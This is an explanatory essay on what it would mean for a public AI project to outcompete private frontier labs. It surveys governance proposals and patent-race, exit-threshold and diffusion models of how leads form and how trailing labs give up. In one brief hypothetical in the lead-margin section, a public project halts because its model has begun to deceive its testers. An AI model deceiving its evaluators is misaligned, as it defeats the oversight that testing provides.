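# What It Would Mean for a Public AI Project to Outcompete Private Frontier Labs

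## What a public AI project is, and three meanings of outcompeting

In a public AI project, one or more governments fund and direct an effort to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. So far private companies have built all of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and rivals such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no government or international body running its own frontier effort. Seven European countries announced a lab in December 2026, but it has not opened yet.

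Since 2024, advisers to the US Congress, think tanks and academics have published plans for public AI projects. Some of these plans count on the project beating the private labs, but talk of winning is often imprecise. At the close of a Paris conference in December 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, declared that Europeans "can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Winning could mean at least three things: having the best model, having the customers, or getting rivals to stop racing.

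### Frontier training and the labs that do it

Frontier training is the research and large training runs meant to produce a model that matches or exceeds the best existing one. In a training run, many thousands of specialised chips work for months to adjust the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until it performs well. The scale of these runs has grown very quickly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calculates that OpenAI used about 10,000 times more computation for GPT-4 than for GPT-2, its model from four years earlier.

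Costs have also risen. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and project $6.6 billion for 2028. They project that the cost of the chip cluster used for it will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These figures exclude salaries, and the group, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, warns that the method has significant limitations. The group projected a little over $1 billion for the leading training run in 2026, while the head of Anthropic had expected $5–10 billion.

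Even a correct price for the final training run understates what a lab spends to stay at the frontier. In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) adds the experiments before the run, the further training after it, and the computing power that the lab's own coding agents use to speed up its research. A private frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, is therefore paying for a continuous programme, all of which it abandons if it gives up.

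Few organisations can afford such a cost. In 2024, Belfield counted four or five technology giants that could, plus the smaller labs that had signed computing partnerships with them. OpenAI might have been publicly funded instead. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company sought public funding before it took private investment, and found no interest.

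### The main public designs

One design is a national crash programme. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The Commission, which Congress set up, also recommends giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI and cloud companies.

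A second design is modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Part of it would give grants to outside teams, much like the American research agency DARPA, and part would use in-house teams for sensitive work.

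Tan and colleagues propose that Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and other middle powers merge their scattered national efforts into one "Public AI Company", modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. The company would train shared base models and sell access to them, while a national entity in each country would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

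The most detailed plan for a dominant project is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation and described in a January 2026 Forethought working note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The founding members would be the United States, four other English-speaking allies and the countries most important to chip-making, except Taiwan. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, since these would need only a simple majority. Releasing a model, or changing what it is trained to aim at, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development, and MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.

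On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It pools public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the lab will be non-profit, with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Work should start in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That funding is roughly a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thought a CERN for AI would need.

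### Holding the capability lead

A project holds the capability lead if its model does more, or does it better, than any rival's, whether or not the models have been released. Testing this would mean giving the same hard tasks to the public model and the best private models, including unreleased ones. The public model would have to be ahead on most of the tasks, and stay ahead over several generations of models. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because labs keep their newest models to themselves for a while, so a public project might lead without being sure of it.

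People want the lead mostly for the time it gives them. MacAskill hopes for breathing space during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Belfield expects a clear leader to feel less pressure to cut corners on testing and security.

The lead margin is the size of the lead, usually in months, but the term is used for two different quantities. Suppose a public project reaches some level of skill in January and a private lab reaches it in July. In July the lab's calendar lag is six months, because the project reached the same level six months earlier. Suppose the project then stops because its model has begun to deceive its testers. The catch-up time is how long the lab needs from that day to reach the point where the project stopped. It determines how long the project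 can pause before the lab catches up, whatever the calendar lag is. The lab may need nine months if it has fewer chips, or only three if researchers have changed employers and taken the methods with them. Such staff moves are one form of diffusion, the passing of methods, results or model behaviour from leader to followers, which also happens through publication, copying or theft.

### Winning the market

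Market share seems easier to observe because one can count users, queries or revenue, but these counts can disagree. A government that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, might gain a huge number of users and no income. Private labs care about the revenue they have left. A lab's second-place income is what it can earn without having the best model. A public project could take most of the world's users and barely reduce that income if those users had never paid.

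The benefits people hope for here are public access and independence. Tan and colleagues complain of publicly funded models that are "not actually being used", and argue that a public model has to find users to be worth the money. By their figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% in France itself.

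Independence alone requires less than that. A country that fears being cut off needs a model good enough for its ministries and firms, and the legal and physical means to run it. It can have both even if most of its citizens keep using an American chatbot.

### Inducing exit

Exit means that a lab decides to give up frontier training, even if it keeps selling AI products. The lab would start no new large training runs, sell its clusters or lease them to others, break up its pretraining teams, and run its products on somebody else's model. A late release or a skipped generation wouldn't count as exit, since a lab that has only slowed down can speed up again.

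Even so, signs of exit are hard to read. Leicht reports that Elon Musk's xAI now rents its computing power to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that firms just behind the frontier see no business case for being second-best. That may be right, but a company can also lease out spare chips one year and train on them the next. Exits may also fail to calm the race, because a lab that drops out can make the remaining labs faster by passing on its equipment and staff, as xAI's chips went to a private competitor. Exits would therefore end the race only if all the serious rivals stopped, including those abroad.

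The reason a lab stops also matters. A public project has outcompeted a lab only if the lab was free to continue and decided that it wasn't worth it. If the lab stops because a law forbids it to continue, or because nobody is allowed to sell it chips, the public project has won through the state's other powers.

### Why one does not bring the others

Leading in capability is different from winning the market, and a public project could do either one alone. A coalition of governments might train a model in a guarded data centre and show it only to its defence ministries, who find that it uncovers software flaws no other system can. The coalition would lead without having any customers. Private labs would lose no sales and might not learn that they were behind. Alternatively, a government might build a middling model into every tax office, school and public phone app, free of charge. Most of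 the population would use it every week, even though a private lab abroad had a far stronger one.

Winning the market and driving private labs out of frontier development can just as easily happen separately. A public chatbot might win 70% of consumers while banks, drug companies and software firms stay with the private labs and pay them enough to finance the next training run. Or the private labs might lose their investors after a string of disappointing training runs and stop training new models, but keep selling their existing ones to 90% of customers.

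A public lead would not necessarily make private labs exit. Suppose the public model is four months ahead. If each private lab decides that it can close the gap and uses the public success to raise more money, the lead has intensified the race. Labs could also exit without being outcompeted, if they conclude that the next generation of models would cost more than customers will ever pay and quit while the public project is still a year behind them.

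Outcompeting in the first sense can lead to outcompeting in the third, but each step has a condition. A better model draws customers away from the private labs only if the project releases it. The labs' income then falls only if those customers were paying, and investors stop making up the shortfall only if they lose hope of a comeback.

### Which meaning each proposal needs

The Commission's crash programme needs the capability lead, and its intended rival is China. The Washington Times (2024) summed up the aim as capabilities beyond anything China has created. In the recommendation, the American labs are contractors, and long government contracts would presumably make them richer. The plan does not require them to lose customers or stop work.

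MacAskill's proposal needs both the lead and exit. He attributes most of the gain from an international project to two features, a monopoly on AGI development, de facto or de jure, and a check on the leading country's slide into dictatorship. A de facto monopoly would include a project so far ahead that the others give up, which is the purest form of outcompeting. But in his design, member countries ban frontier training outside the project without waiting for competitors to give up. Other countries that agree to stop receive cheap access to the models, a share of the equity and a promise that members won't use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refuse are shut out of AI-related trade. He also wants much larger training runs than companies would otherwise pay for, to keep the project decisively ahead of any remaining competition and to make the work attractive to the companies it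 hires. Exit within member countries therefore comes from the ban, and the project needs its lead against the countries that refuse to stop. MacAskill lists bureaucracy, and falling behind because of it, among the drawbacks of an international project.

Belfield reaches nearly the same outcome by gentler means. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and one main contractor leads. In the pilot phase, the partnership explicitly doesn't compete with the private labs. It orders the next generation of AI chips in advance, trains one frontier model with the companies' help, and scales up if that goes well. It doesn't "fold in" the remaining projects until the fourth phase. Belfield says this would not mean banning private frontier training. Chip-makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps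 at some point exclusively, and sell them to others when the next generation arrived. Private developers could join the partnership, train smaller models, or build on the partnership's models.

For a lab that wants to stay independent, this differs little from a ban. Without current chips it can't train frontier models, however much money its investors offer, so the allocation of chips forces it out of the frontier. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to one. He also ranks the allied partnership below both private and national projects on feasibility, but above them on most other criteria.

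Bostrom argues for leaving AGI development to companies. In his "open global investment" model, people and governments worldwide buy shares in the AGI developers, and the host government regulates the firms and promises not to seize them. He thinks that property law is more robust than any institution created specially for AGI, and that foreign shareholders have less reason to start a rival effort. He also points out that a project nationalised by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. In the version with several companies, the race stays roughly as it is, and Bostrom concedes that if one firm holds back a harmful product, another may supply it. In the version with a single favoured company, governments could subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that it can buy those competitors.

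MacAskill, Belfield and Bostrom (in his single-company version) disagree about who should own the dominant developer, but none of them relies on the quality of its models alone to make it dominant. Each adds a law, a hold on the chip supply or a purchase. Their plans therefore lend little support to the idea that a public project could displace its rivals simply by building better models. They don't prove that competition would fail, since a careful designer might want a ban even where a technical lead would probably be enough.

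The remaining proposals don't require a public project to displace private labs. Abecassis and colleagues write for "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computing capacity but not enough to keep up alone. Their partnership "need not dominate the frontier" and would have no duty to pursue profit or market share. But it would have to stay close to the frontier, because they doubt that following at a distance is safe. Foreign providers can withdraw access, security agencies may stop the release of the strongest open-weight models, and the leaders can use their revenue to widen the gap. The Centre for Future Generations wants an institution that works on problems industry is unlikely to tackle and that could one day, though not immediately, push the limits of capability. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) describes an international lab that would give away its base models as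 utility-grade infrastructure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a still more modest goal for middle powers, which can't match the United States or China across the board but need enough capacity to keep a choice.

Leicht belongs in this group because of his motive, not his budget. He wrote in June 2026, just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity that had nothing to do with the allies who lost access. He argues that if this can happen, and if frontier models are decisive, a country needs one of its own. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, with more than half going to some three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. He says the essay can be read either as a plan or as a demonstration that the project will never happen.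 Despite the price, the project succeeds once its members have a frontier model that nobody can switch off, even if OpenAI and Anthropic carry on exactly as before.

The Airbus plan is the only public design that depends on success in the market. Tan and colleagues want a company that must compete with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek to survive in the long term, and whose managers answer to customers before politicians. They think it should first build demand for existing open models, which they consider good enough, rather than begin with a $2 billion frontier model. The company could therefore start winning users well before it could claim to lead in AI. They don't ask the private labs to stop.

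### What the evidence has to settle

Hoping that competition alone will end the race therefore goes further than most of the published plans do, and whether that hope is realistic depends on two questions. The first is how large a public project's lead would have to be, and how long it would have to last, before private labs that were free to continue chose to exit. A lead of four months might only spur them on, while one of four years might drive them out, but the plans that rely on a lead give no threshold.

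The other is about money. If a public project pulled ahead, who would keep funding the labs behind it, and for how long? A trailing lab can draw on its own revenue, the profits of a parent company such as Google's, investors who expect it to retake the lead, or a government that wants a national champion. Leicht believes that firms near the frontier already see no viable business in being second. Belfield, writing two years earlier, saw companies and investors ready to put in tens of billions of dollars because they expected a clear financial return.

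## Economic models of when a trailing lab gives up

Since around 1980, economists have studied when a firm that is behind in a research race should stop spending. Their standard case is the patent race, in which two firms work on the same invention and only the first to finish earns anything. If the prize is a commanding position in AI instead of a patent, the follower's decision resembles that of a private lab trailing a public leader. The two situations are only partly alike, and how well the models apply depends largely on the differences.

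### When a tiny lead is enough

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe a race in which a one-day head start makes the other firm quit at once. Each firm pays a fixed amount for every month of research. Its chance of making the discovery in any month rises with the amount of research it has already done and depends on nothing else. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms stayed in until one made the discovery, both would expect a loss.

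The follower quits because it reasons backwards from what would happen if both firms carried on. Eventually the leader would have enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival that never leaves. The follower, with one day's less experience, would still expect a loss, so it would have to drop out by then. The leader can work this out too and has no reason to leave earlier. Since nothing the follower spends in the meantime will drive the leader out, it does better to quit now.

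The follower leaves because it can never become the favourite, even though it might well have won. Discovery in this race is partly luck, so a firm one day behind has nearly the same chance as the leader.

The result depends on several assumptions holding at once. The firms compete for one prize, and the runner-up gets nothing. Each firm can see how far the other has progressed. Neither can work faster than the other, so the order never changes, and a firm that leaves can't come back. Frontier AI fits these assumptions poorly. A trailing lab can sell a second-best model, it keeps its newest work private for a while, and it may discover a training method that the leader lacks.

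### How a follower gets back in

Fudenberg and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions themselves. In one version, the race has two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as a research idea that works, before it can start on the product. A follower that happens to make the preliminary invention first takes the lead and may drive out the former leader. Depending on the costs and odds, the follower quits at the start, continues until a set date and then quits if neither firm has made the preliminary invention, or stays in unless the leader makes it early.

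In another version, each firm learns what its rival did only at the end of each period. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins, and luck plays no part. In each period, a firm can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower one step behind can therefore draw level before the leader can respond, but a follower two steps behind can't, so it drops out.

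As an invented example of the close case, suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20, and the leader has two steps left while the follower has three. If the leader were certain to take a single step, the follower would take a double step and catch up. If the leader were certain to take a double step, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for a double step it didn't need. So both have to be unpredictable. In the model's solution, the leader takes a single step two times in three, which leaves the follower with nothing to gain on average by staying. The follower quits about 94% of the time and otherwise takes a double step.

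In this version, a bigger prize makes close rivals compete harder and for longer, but it doesn't bring back a follower that is two steps behind, because that follower has no chance of winning. The shorter the period of secrecy, the smaller the lead that drives the follower out. A lead is therefore decisive if a rival couldn't close it before the leader noticed. That seems to favour a public leader that can inspect private labs. It also means that a public project can't discourage rivals with a lead it hides.

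### Discouraged laggards

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers let two players respond to each other move by move, again with no luck involved. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the opening stage, if at all. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), explains that being "far enough ahead" depends not only on distance from the finish but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is, and how efficiently each does research. On this reasoning, a government that wants the lead more than any company does, and can wait longer for a return, could deter rivals with a smaller technical lead, though a slow, bureaucratic project would need a larger one.

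In models where progress depends partly on luck, followers are more likely to slow down than to drop out. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower catches up. Vickers's thesis contains a version closer to a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Both players slow down markedly after one takes the lead, but neither stops until the contest is over.

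AI labs also race repeatedly, once for each new generation of models. Vickers studied a sequence of patent races and found that the outcome depends on how fiercely the firms compete for customers between races. Intense competition can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let the firms keep overtaking each other. If this holds for AI, a price war would make a lead more durable.

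Laboratory experiments only partly support the theory. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had participants play the 1987 race. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not move towards monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found results closer to the prediction, with tied players making the most effort and followers the least. People seem to try less hard when they fall behind, but they quit less readily than the 1983 model implies.

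### A simple exit rule

A rule of thumb brings these considerations together. A lab pays for another generation of models if

p × V + S > C

where p is its chance of overtaking the leader, V is the extra value of being first, S is its second-place income and C is the cost of the next generation. Rearranged, the lab quits when p falls below (C − S) ÷ V.

The figures in this example are invented. Let V be $500 billion and C be $20 billion. A lab with no second-place income quits when p falls below 4%, because its chance of overtaking is then worth less than $20 billion. If it can earn $15 billion from its models while in second place, its chance of overtaking only has to be worth the remaining $5 billion, so it quits when p falls below 1%. If S is above $20 billion, the lab never quits, because second-place income alone covers the cost of the next model.

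These thresholds are low. A lab that rates its chances at one in twenty stays in even if it earns nothing in the meantime. The relevant p is the lab's own estimate, or its investors', and people who found AI companies are unlikely to be pessimistic about them. In the hidden-progress race, a bigger prize couldn't make a distant follower compete because p was exactly zero, so the prize's expected value was zero whatever its size. With even a small chance of a breakthrough, a very large V can keep a lab in the race for a long time.

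A lab that exits can still sell AI products, so S should include only the income it would lose by giving up frontier training. This makes quitting more likely. If the lab would earn $15 billion with a new second-best model and $9 billion without one, S is $6 billion, and the lab quits below 2.8%.

A long lead also means the follower has to pay for several generations to catch up. If catching up takes three generations at $20 billion each, a lab without income has to risk $60 billion for the same prize, and it quits if its chance of winning is below 12%. A lab that earns $15 billion per generation has to risk only $15 billion in total, so its threshold is 3%. Second-place income therefore matters far more in a long chase than in a short one. The number of generations depends on the catch-up time, which in turn depends on diffusion.

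### What a public leader can change

A public project that keeps its model off the market, such as a coalition that shows it only to defence ministries, does not change S. If the project is secret, the labs' estimates of p also stay the same, so they have almost no reason to leave.

Selling the public model at cost, or giving it away, directly reduces S, the income a lab earns from second place. If S falls from $15 billion to $3 billion in a single-generation race, the minimum chance of winning at which the lab will continue rises from 1% to 3.4%. Removing the last $3 billion raises it only to 4%. Because the prize is 25 times the cost of continuing, a lab that has lost every customer will still carry on if it believes it has a 5% chance of winning and can borrow the money.

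A public leader that gives its model away may also reduce V. A company that overtook the project could charge only for the difference between its own model and the free one, and only until the project caught up again. This changes the numbers more than any change to S. With S at zero and V at $100 billion, the lab quits if its chance of winning is below 20%. If V falls to $40 billion, it quits below 50%. If V is less than $20 billion, it quits even when it is certain to win.

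Whether V would fall that far depends on what the prize is. Banks and drug companies might pay a great deal for a slightly better model if their competitors had it. Some investors care more about reaching AGI first than about sales. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate every field, including the military, and that second place is worth roughly nothing. Anyone who believes this sets S near zero and V enormously high, and a free public chatbot doesn't change those estimates. Because V is a future prize, a promise to give models away reduces it only as far as investors expect the government to keep that promise.

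Tan's remedies include sharing the prize with the loser, which lowers V by narrowing the difference between first and second place. A share paid only to labs that keep training frontier models would increase S and help them stay in the race. A share paid whether or not they continue would reduce V without adding to S. Paying only labs that stop would work best, because it would add to the cost of staying. In the example with S at $15 billion, a $10 billion payment for stopping raises the threshold from 1% to 3%. MacAskill's offer of cheap access and equity to countries that agree not to compete follows the same logic.

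### How many months of lead

The rule gives a threshold for p, but a public project would want to know how many months of lead that threshold corresponds to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to convert it, though its model was built for another purpose.

Gan looks at the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A faster lab arrives earlier and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but speed increases the risk of a catastrophe that would leave all three with nothing.

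A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but a later one still has a chance, for instance because customers may switch to its model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Three racing labs get through the period in 18 months. If a common rule set one research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. To explain the difference, Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to cut cumulative hazard, the total danger over the period, before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough. A racing lab requires 0.083, 33 times as much. About nine-tenths of that comes from the contest, and the rest comes from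 impatience and from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates. With no reward for arriving early, the labs would take 55 months.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the contest were half as decisive, the race would take 29 months.

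With one leader and one follower, Gan's odds formula gives the lead at which the follower's chance drops to any chosen level. The table combines this formula with the invented exit figures for a single generation that costs $20 billion. Gan doesn't use his formula this way.

| What the public leader does | V ($ billion) | S ($ billion) | Lab quits when p is below | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
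| Keeps its model off the market | 500 | 15 | 1% | 61 months |
| Sells at cost | 500 | 3 | 3.4% | 45 months |
| Gives the model away | 500 | 0 | 4% | 42 months |
| Gives it away, and V falls | 100 | 0 | 20% | 18 months |
| Gives it away, and V falls further | 40 | 0 | 50% | any lead |

These figures in months are too uncertain to plan around. They would all halve if the contest were twice as decisive and double if it were half as decisive, so the first row could be anything from two and a half years to ten. The pattern is more reliable. As long as first place remains hugely valuable, a lead of a few months is far too short to make the follower exit, and eliminating the follower's income shortens the necessary lead by less than a third. A lead of a year or two is enough only when V has fallen a long way.

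Gan's own model can't show a lab giving up, because every lab always does some research and the payoffs leave out income from customers. Gan also considers a case where one lab holds back alone, much like a public leader using its lead to pause. When one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All of them would work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would endanger everyone through that frontier, so each would take into account all the danger it added. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

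This result doesn't apply to a public project that publishes its findings while private labs keep theirs secret. The labs would get the public findings for free and add their own. In the exit rule, this lowers C and raises p, and both changes keep the labs in the race.

### Stopping because of the danger

A lab might also stop because it fears that going further will lead to disaster. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, and the risk ends once both have stopped.

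Each firm compares the profit it would gain from further progress with the added risk of disaster. If another month of progress would add 5% to its profits and carry a 2% risk of disaster, it continues. Once the risk exceeds 5%, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. When the firms can see each other perfectly, neither goes beyond this point, because whichever stops first knows that the other will notice and then want to stop as well.

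Delays in learning that a rival has stopped undermine this. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If noticing takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Trust matters as much as visibility. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops racing, whatever the danger. If the firms trust each other little, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or both race forever. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

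Better monitoring can make cooperation harder at first. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is the sensible type. Speeding up detection first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together. Cooperation becomes possible again only when detection is roughly four times faster than when that equilibrium disappeared.

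Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, and the danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of it. The paper compares two possible equilibria, racing and "pacing", which means keeping the frontier level with safety. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the disaster rate reaches 0.5 a year, and racing stops being one above 1.

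In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always runs at full speed until it catches up, which is the reverse of what a follower does in a patent race. The leader may pause and wait for it. A public leader that paused for safety should therefore expect private labs to use the time to close the gap. A leader that has got too far ahead of safety doesn't wait, because it would lose too much growth during a pause and be exposed to the danger for too long.

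Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain when risk is in the middle range. If firms see each other's work only on release, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before anyone can respond. For example, if pacing means working at half speed and releases lag by six months, a firm that secretly worked at full speed would be three months of work ahead by the time its rival noticed. At high risk, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal models before release.

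Neither paper includes a cost of research, so a firm never leaves because it can't afford the next model. The papers explain why two labs might agree to hold back but say little about a lab that is losing. They do suggest that a visible public leader that private labs believe is willing to stop has more influence over them than a secret one with the same lead.

### A leader that doesn't need a profit

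The firms in these models all want money, but a public project may not. Vickers comes closest to modeling such a project with a race in which one player doesn't care about winning the patent and only wants to keep its rival from getting it. This aim gives the player some strategic advantage. A project founded to keep AGI out of any single company's hands would be in a similar position. In the 1983 race, the follower's only hope was that the leader would drop out first, and it would have no such hope against a government that won't quit over losses.

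The same stubbornness makes it harder to get everyone to stop. To a private lab, a government committed to staying ahead no matter what looks much like the type that never stops, and that low trust keeps both sides racing. A public project could have the opposite effect if it counted the harm to citizens as well as its own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players took social losses into account.

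A public project can also charge less than a company would. Economists call a market with both state-owned and profit-seeking firms a mixed oligopoly. An invented example shows how far a public competitor might reduce S. Suppose customers will pay a price of 100 minus the total quantity on sale. Suppose also that each extra unit costs a lab more to supply than the last, because the lab runs short of chips and electricity, so the tenth unit costs 10, the twentieth costs 20, and so on. Two private labs would each sell 25 units at a price of 50 and make about 940 before paying for research. If a public lab replaces one of them and expands until the price only just covers the cost of its last unit, the public lab sells 40 units and the private lab sells 20. The price falls to 40, and the private lab makes 600 before paying for research.

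The private lab has lost about a third of its income. If the next generation costs 700 to develop, the lab could afford it when competing with a private rival but not with the public one. It keeps the rest of its income because the public lab can't serve everybody cheaply. If extra units cost no more than the first and both labs were equally efficient, the public lab would supply the whole market at cost and leave its rival nothing. So a public project's effect on S depends on both how good its model is and how much computing power it has for customers. Releasing the model with open weights would remove the limit set by the project's own computing power, since other companies could run the model on their own chips.

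Low prices have a drawback even for the public. In this example, the public lab's last unit costs twice as much to supply as a private lab's. With three or more private labs in the market, society would be better off if the public lab set its prices the way they do. A finance ministry might well make that argument after a few years of losses.

A private lab's chance of overtaking the public project includes the chance that the project loses its funding, so private investors would watch for signs of a cut. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a new government cuts the project's budget. The chance of a cut within four years is then 34%, which gives each of three equally placed private labs about an 11% chance of taking the lead that way. If V is $500 billion, that chance is worth roughly $57 billion to each lab. Developing four generations of models, one a year, would cost a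 lab $80 billion, so a lab with no income quits. A lab that earns $15 billion a year in second place needs only another $20 billion, so it can afford to wait.

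## Models of how a lead shrinks or grows

In the classic patent-race models, the leader starts with a given lead and the follower decides whether to quit. In AI, the lead changes during the race. A public project that launches a year ahead may be three months ahead, or more than a year ahead, when investors next decide whether to fund its rivals. Investors care about whether the lead is growing or shrinking, which depends mostly on how fast followers learn from the leader and how much the leader's better AI models speed up its own research.

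### The follower equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a simple model of followers learning from a leader. He is writing about two rival countries that might agree to pause AI development together. Applying his equation to a public project and private labs is an extension he doesn't make, and it changes some of the numbers a good deal. The equation is

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

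where a is what the follower achieves through its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and gains quickly. Once it has nearly caught up, there is little left to copy and it has to rely on its own research.

If the leader advances by ν (nu) a month, the gap grows by ν and shrinks by a + δG. These balance when the gap reaches

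G = (ν − a) ÷ δ

Suppose a public project gains 10 points of capability a month, a private lab gains 2 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. Whatever the project's starting lead, it eventually settles near 80 points, or eight months of the project's progress. A lead of 160 points initially shrinks by 8 points a month, because the lab gains 2 from its own work and 16 from diffusion, while a lead of 40 points initially grows by 4 points a month. After two years, these leads are about 87 and 76 points.

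Halving diffusion doubles the lasting lead, in this case from 80 points to 160. But the lead would take about 14 months to make half of that gain, so a project that tightens its security today has to wait for most of the benefit.

In this model, a leader can't extend its lead indefinitely by advancing faster, because faster progress also gives followers more to copy. Even a lab that does no research of its own ends up only 1 ÷ δ months behind a leader that advances steadily, or ten months in the example. Most of the leads that the exit rule called for were 18 months or longer, and a steady lead of 18 months requires diffusion below about 5.6% a month.

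### How long a leader can stop

Suppose the leader halts. Gan's calibration puts δ at 0.106, so diffusion alone would halve the gap about every 6.5 months and never quite close it. The follower's own research closes the rest. When the follower's research speed is constant, the total catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

In the invented example, this comes to 16 months, twice the lab's eight-month calendar lag. The lab had been keeping pace mostly by copying, and it slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

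In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. The calibration also shows that the gap between the two can widen while the lag in months stays constant. His parameters imply that the leader initially advances about 1.6 times as fast as the follower, but the follower stays six months behind because it advances at the speed the leader had six months earlier.

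The six months and the 12 months are both assumptions from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026 after about a week's work. The group thinks the American lead over China is about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan took the middle of the four-to-eight-month range and solved for the values of δ and a that fit.

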